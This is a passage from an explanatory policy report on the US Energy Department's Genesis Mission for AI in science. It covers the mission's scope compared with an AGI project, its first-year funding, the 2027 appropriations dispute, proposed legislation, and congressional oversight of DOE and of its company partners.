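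Revoking the order would end the duties to keep a common list of challenges, coordinate agencies' work on them and report to the president. Other agencies would then have less reason to take part in DOE's AI program. Revocation would not shut down DOE's supercomputers or automatically cancel its research awards, which depend on other laws and on money from Congress, so DOE could still have a large AI program.

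### Is Genesis a national AGI project?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that can match or exceed people at nearly all intellectual work. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended that Congress establish and fund a "Manhattan Project-like" program to acquire AGI. The commission wanted Congress to give the executive branch broad authority to sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data center companies. It published this advice on November 19, 2024, the same day a Senate committee approved the DOE bill without its main funding.

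Trump's order also mentions the Manhattan Project and a race for dominance in AI, but not AGI. It establishes the mission to speed up "the application of AI for transformative scientific discovery" and calls for models for specific scientific fields. Gil told Brookhaven's staff that DOE was pursuing the mission "not because we're AI lovers" but to do better science. The goal of the commission's program would have been a general AI system, whereas Genesis uses AI as a tool for research on subjects such as fusion and the power grid.

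DOE's more recent language could give a different impression. In *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026), published in October, DOE announced $159 million for 12 projects. "Superintelligence" normally means a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities, but the projects included a simulation of a fusion device, a database of RNA structures and a system for managing geothermal reservoirs. The RNA project's title still refers to "AI Advantage", while DOE's description of it refers to "SI models".

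The new wording came from Trump, who ordered agencies in September to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*). The order gave his science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*). DOE's October announcement therefore used the term before the definition was due, and is poor evidence of a change in the department's aims.

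DOE's interest in building more models is a better reason to keep the question open. Bennet (2026), in *DOE Seeks Input for Genesis Mission Initiative to Build Open-Weight AI Models*, reported in August that the department wanted advice on models whose trained parameters others could download. These could be narrow scientific tools or general enough to compete with AI companies' models. Genesis could also contribute to AGI indirectly, since one of its challenges is to design more efficient chips for AI computing.

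For now, Genesis is a national project to use AI in science. The president could change that to some extent without waiting for Congress. Section 5501 already lets DOE do research on AI itself, and the secretary could add general-purpose AI to the list of challenges at an annual update. A program on the scale the commission had in mind would still need funding from Congress.

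## Money, company partners and oversight in the mission's first year

President Trump's order gave DOE a long list of tasks but no money to carry them out. In the mission's first year, the department paid for most of its awards from its regular budget, with some money from a law Congress had passed more than four months before the order. Federal agencies have since pledged $5 billion and companies $2.5 billion, but neither figure is a new appropriation. When the White House asked Congress for $1.2 billion for a DOE office to run the mission, appropriators in both chambers refused.

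### Where the first awards came from

The budget law that Trump signed on July 4, 2025 gave DOE $150 million to work toward self-improving AI models for science, mainly by cleaning and preparing data. It gave the National Nuclear Security Administration another $115 million to speed up its work with AI. Both sums were on top of the annual budget, but Congress approved them before the Genesis Mission existed.

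DOE announced $320 million in awards on December 10, 2025, which mission director Darío Gil called "the first", according to FedScoop. *Genesis Mission Starting to Take Shape* (Zhang, 2025) reports that Argonne received $30 million for a consortium that will build AI models for several scientific fields. Four laboratories shared $40 million for the American Science Cloud, which will give outside researchers access to models and data. Other awards combined computing with particle physics, nuclear science and related fields. DOE had opened some of the competitions for these awards in 2024, the year it proposed FASST.

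Brian Babin, the Texas Republican who chairs the House Science Committee, credited the July law with "helping to kickstart Genesis". But even if DOE had put all $150 million for science into these awards, it would still have needed $170 million from elsewhere. IFP, a think tank, traces most of the money to DOE's regular appropriations, including money for work the Office of Science was already funding, and to the laboratories' own research funds.

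Existing law allows DOE to spend money on AI research, so this is not improper in itself. But the $320 million is a poor measure of how much research Genesis added, because some of those projects would probably have gone ahead under another name.

DOE then offered $293 million for teams to work on its list of scientific challenges. Gil told Axios that more than 5,000 proposals came in, about two and a half times as many as in DOE's next-largest competition. The department chose 278 projects in July 2026 and added 18 in October, including 12 larger awards that averaged about $13 million. It also announced $96 million for early-career researchers (Graham, 2026, *Energy debuts new Genesis Mission, quantum computing initiatives*). IFP's account of the funding includes this competition, so most of the $293 million also came from existing budgets.

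### The $5 billion and the $2.5 billion

On July 22, 2026, the White House announced that about 15 federal agencies had pledged a total of $5 billion. Stan (2026), in *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research*, reported the pledge together with DOE's 278 projects, but the competition for those projects had offered less than a tenth of that amount.

Congress had not passed any fiscal 2027 appropriations for Genesis when the agencies made the $5 billion pledge, so they were promising money they already had or money that Congress might not give them. It is unclear how much of the $5 billion would have gone to similar research anyway.

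*U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* (Kovac, 2026) reports that on the day of the announcement, Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told lawmakers that total federal research funding would fall in 2027. An agency can spend more on Genesis while its budget shrinks. The White House had asked Congress to cut the National Science Foundation by 55 percent, to about $3.96 billion, and planned to concentrate the remainder on AI, quantum research and Genesis. Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills* reports that the House committee proposed $7 billion and the Senate committee about $8.83 billion.

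The companies' $2.5 billion consists of computing time, access to AI models and similar support, according to Wilkinson. It could be very useful to a laboratory that is short of computers, but DOE cannot use it to pay a chemist or repair an X-ray source. Its dollar value depends on how the companies price it. Computing with a list price of $1 million may cost a company much less to provide.

| Source | Amount | Kind of support |
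|---|---|---|
| July 2025 budget law | $265 million | New money, approved before the order |
| December 2025 awards | $320 million | Mostly existing DOE budgets, with some money from the July law |
| 2026 project competition | $293 million offered | Mostly existing DOE budgets, with some money from the July law |
| Federal agencies' pledge | More than $5 billion | Mix of new and existing money unclear |
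| Companies' commitments | $2.5 billion | Mostly computing and access to models |

Adding these figures together would count some money twice, because the awards include some of the money from the July law and the agencies' pledge may include some of the awards.

### The dispute over the 2027 budget

In April 2026 the White House requested $1.2 billion for a new DOE Office of Artificial Intelligence and Quantum, which would oversee Genesis. In the same budget, it proposed cutting the Office of Science by $1.1 billion, or 13 percent. Together the two offices would have had about $8.34 billion, slightly more than the $8.25 billion the Office of Science received for 2026.

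According to the Congressional Research Service's *Energy and Water Development* (2026), the White House wanted to fund the new office by transferring unspent money from the 2021 infrastructure law, not through the annual budget. DOE could spend that money only once, but a cut to the Office of Science would have lowered the starting point for later budgets. Within a few years, DOE would have had to request new money for Genesis while running a smaller science program.

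The House Appropriations Committee left the transfer out of its bill, but its Republican majority described the bill as "furthering" Trump's Genesis order. The committee approved the bill 34 to 25 on May 20. It would give the Office of Science $8.525 billion, more than the office received for 2026.

The committee also told DOE that Genesis projects must fit the "original purpose and intent" of the programs that pay for them, according to *House Appropriators Pass the Fiscal Year (FY) 2027 Energy and Water Appropriations* (Kuo, 2026). Under that rule, DOE could presumably use its biology budget for an AI model of soil microbes, but would have trouble using it for a fusion simulator. The committee also asked for more detail on the mission's costs and infrastructure needs, according to *FY2027 Appropriations Update* (Villafranca, 2026).

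The committee's report also limits how DOE may move money between programs. DOE should do so only when something unforeseen happens, must tell the committee promptly, and may not use the moved money to start new programs. Instructions in a committee report are not law, but agencies usually follow them because the same committee will write their next budget.

The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released its draft on November 12. It recommended a ceiling of roughly $467.8 million for Genesis work across three DOE offices, Wilkinson reported. That is close to the $455 million DOE requested for all its AI projects in fiscal 2025, and about a fifth of the $2.4 billion a year in the original Senate bill. Unlike the separate fund the White House wanted, a ceiling limits how much those offices may spend on Genesis, which partly protects their other research.

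Congress had not settled the matter by late November. A temporary law keeps DOE running at its 2026 funding level until midnight on December 11, 2026. Gil was still lobbying for more funding and told Wilkinson, "I have no bigger priority in my life than Congress."

### Would a law improve oversight?

The GENESIS Act (H.R. 6360), introduced in the House on December 2, 2025, would give the order "the force and effect of law". AIP's bill tracker entry, *Growth, Energy, and National Excellence through Science, Innovation, and Security (GENESIS) Act* (2025), lists two Republican cosponsors, no Democrats and no action after introduction. If Congress does not pass the bill before the current session ends in January 2027, it will expire, as the DOE bills did two years earlier.

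Gil, who wants a bipartisan law, told Axios that he was having "very active discussions" with members of both chambers. By November he was giving demonstrations and technical help to the relevant committees.

A law that adopted the order unchanged would make the mission harder to cancel. But judging by the order's text, it would not require DOE to report to Congress, because the annual report would still go only to the president. The law would not provide any money either.

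Outsiders might not gain much from such a law. If Congress enacted the whole text, it would presumably also enact the clause that denies them enforceable rights, and a university would have little more chance of suing over a missed duty than it has now.

Congress could fix the reporting problem with a short amendment requiring DOE to send the annual report to the House and Senate science and appropriations committees. The amendment could also require the report to show spending by program and list new awards separately from renamed ones. The House appropriators' request for cost details already does part of this, but such instructions normally come with one year's budget, so Congress would have to renew them.

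### Is Genesis taking money from other research?

When DOE reorganized its science offices in late 2025, observers told the journalist Adrian Cho that the Office of Science could shrink into an "office of misfit research". One longtime observer, who did not want to be named, warned, "We can't abandon the rest of science." A year later, in the interview *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026), Gil disputed reports that his office was diverting research funds to Genesis.

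Both sides may be partly right. If a nuclear physics program pays for an AI model of nuclear collisions, the money stays in nuclear physics, and DOE can reasonably deny that it diverted anything. However, a physicist whose experiment doesn't use AI has less money to compete for. The House committee's rule would prevent DOE from using one field's budget for another field's project. But it would do little to help the physicist, because the AI model would still fit the program's purpose.

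DOE's 2027 budget request gives critics some support. Its *FY 2027 Congressional Justification* names AI, and Genesis in particular, as a primary focus of the Office of Science but requests $1.1 billion less for the office. The request would have cut funding for biological and environmental research by 54 percent, from $854 million to $396 million. The House committee restored most of that money, bringing the total to $800 million.

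Deborah Ross of North Carolina, the senior Democrat on the House energy subcommittee that oversees DOE research, was enthusiastic about Genesis at a hearing in December 2025, but said that the administration had terminated billions of dollars in grants and "fired world-class scientists". Navin Girishankar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, told Axios that the goal of American scientific leadership was hard to reconcile with four decades of falling public spending on research. His criticism also applies to Congress and earlier presidents.

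Like the critics who want a larger research budget, Gil thinks money is short. He told Wilkinson that the mission was "limited by funding at the scale of the impact we ought to be having". His remark leaves open which projects DOE would protect if Congress provides less than he wants.

Members of the Energy Sciences Coalition, which represents scientists in universities, companies and laboratories who depend on DOE, seem willing to support Genesis as long as the rest of the science budget grows too. In September the coalition (2026) asked the administration to request at least $10 billion for the Office of Science in fiscal 2028. Its first priority was research in the physical sciences and other core fields, but it proposed a larger increase for a group of national missions that included Genesis, quantum technology and fusion ($600 million) than for foundational research ($400 million).

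### What Congress has learned

The House Science Committee held its hearing on the order on December 10, 2025, about two weeks after Trump signed it. Gil was the only witness, according to Hill Heat's *Review of the Department of Energy Re-Organization* (2025). All 17 laboratory directors sat in the audience. Members could question the person running the mission but did not hear from an auditor, an outside scientist or a company that might benefit.

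Jeff Hurd, a Colorado Republican, asked how long the mission would take, and Gil did not give a timeframe. He said success could be measured by computing capacity, the size and readiness of datasets, how well the models solve problems, and whether scientists use them. These are sensible measures, but a laboratory could have more computers and more people using AI without making more discoveries.

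Members also asked whether Genesis would duplicate other agencies' work. Gil replied that those agencies had come to DOE hoping to avoid duplication and to use what it was building. His answer was plausible, but the committee would need a list of each agency's projects and spending to check it.

DOE's response to a separate inquiry suggests Congress may have trouble getting such records. Zoe Lofgren of California, the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, wrote to Energy Secretary Chris Wright on September 28, 2026 about awards DOE had canceled. She said that she and her colleagues had been trying to investigate for more than 15 months and that DOE had "thwarted our oversight repeatedly". She asked for the names of the officials who reviewed the awards, the one-page summaries they used and their assessments of the awards DOE canceled in May and October 2025. The House Science Committee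 Democrats' *Lofgren Demands Answers to Overdue Oversight Requests Regarding DOE Award Terminations* (2026) gives her side.

Lofgren's requests show how little a lawmaker in the minority can do if a department doesn't answer, since the majority normally controls a committee's power to issue subpoenas. The requests are not about Genesis, so they are not evidence that DOE is hiding problems with the mission. The problem affects both parties. In 2024 John Barrasso, a Republican, complained that President Biden's energy department had classified a report on security at the laboratories.

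Appropriators can put more pressure on DOE because they control its money, but they too have had trouble tracking that money. Democrats on the House Appropriations Committee have filed a brief in a lawsuit over the administration's attempts to take down a website that the law requires. The site shows how the White House budget office releases appropriated funds to agencies. Without it, outsiders would find it harder to tell whether a research program received the money Congress approved for it.

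### What the companies get

DOE made its first agreements with 24 organizations in December 2025. The Genesis Mission Consortium, through which companies and others take part in the mission, followed. It had about 40 members in July 2026 and around 70 by November. Gil said the aim was "to bring all the stakeholders to the table", including universities and philanthropies.

Democrats at the December hearing pressed Gil on data privacy and on whether DOE would work with a diverse range of partners, according to the trade publication MeriTalk. A consortium of 70 members partly addresses the worry about favoritism, but what each member receives matters more than membership. A small company might only attend meetings while a large one trains its models on decades of laboratory data.

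The companies' contributions also create a possible conflict of interest, although there is no public evidence that such a conflict has affected a DOE decision. If a company gives a laboratory free access to its AI model, scientists may build their software around it. When the laboratory later chooses a model to buy, the company would have an advantage over its competitors, and perhaps inside knowledge of what the laboratory needs. DOE's laboratory contractors work under conflict-of-interest rules, but the Genesis order does not set comparable rules for the companies.

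DOE could address much of this by publishing the terms of its agreements without secret technical details. Lawmakers would need to see what each company contributed, which data and computers it could use, whether it could keep what its models learned, and who at DOE approved the arrangement. They could then compare the $2.5 billion in support with what the companies received in return.
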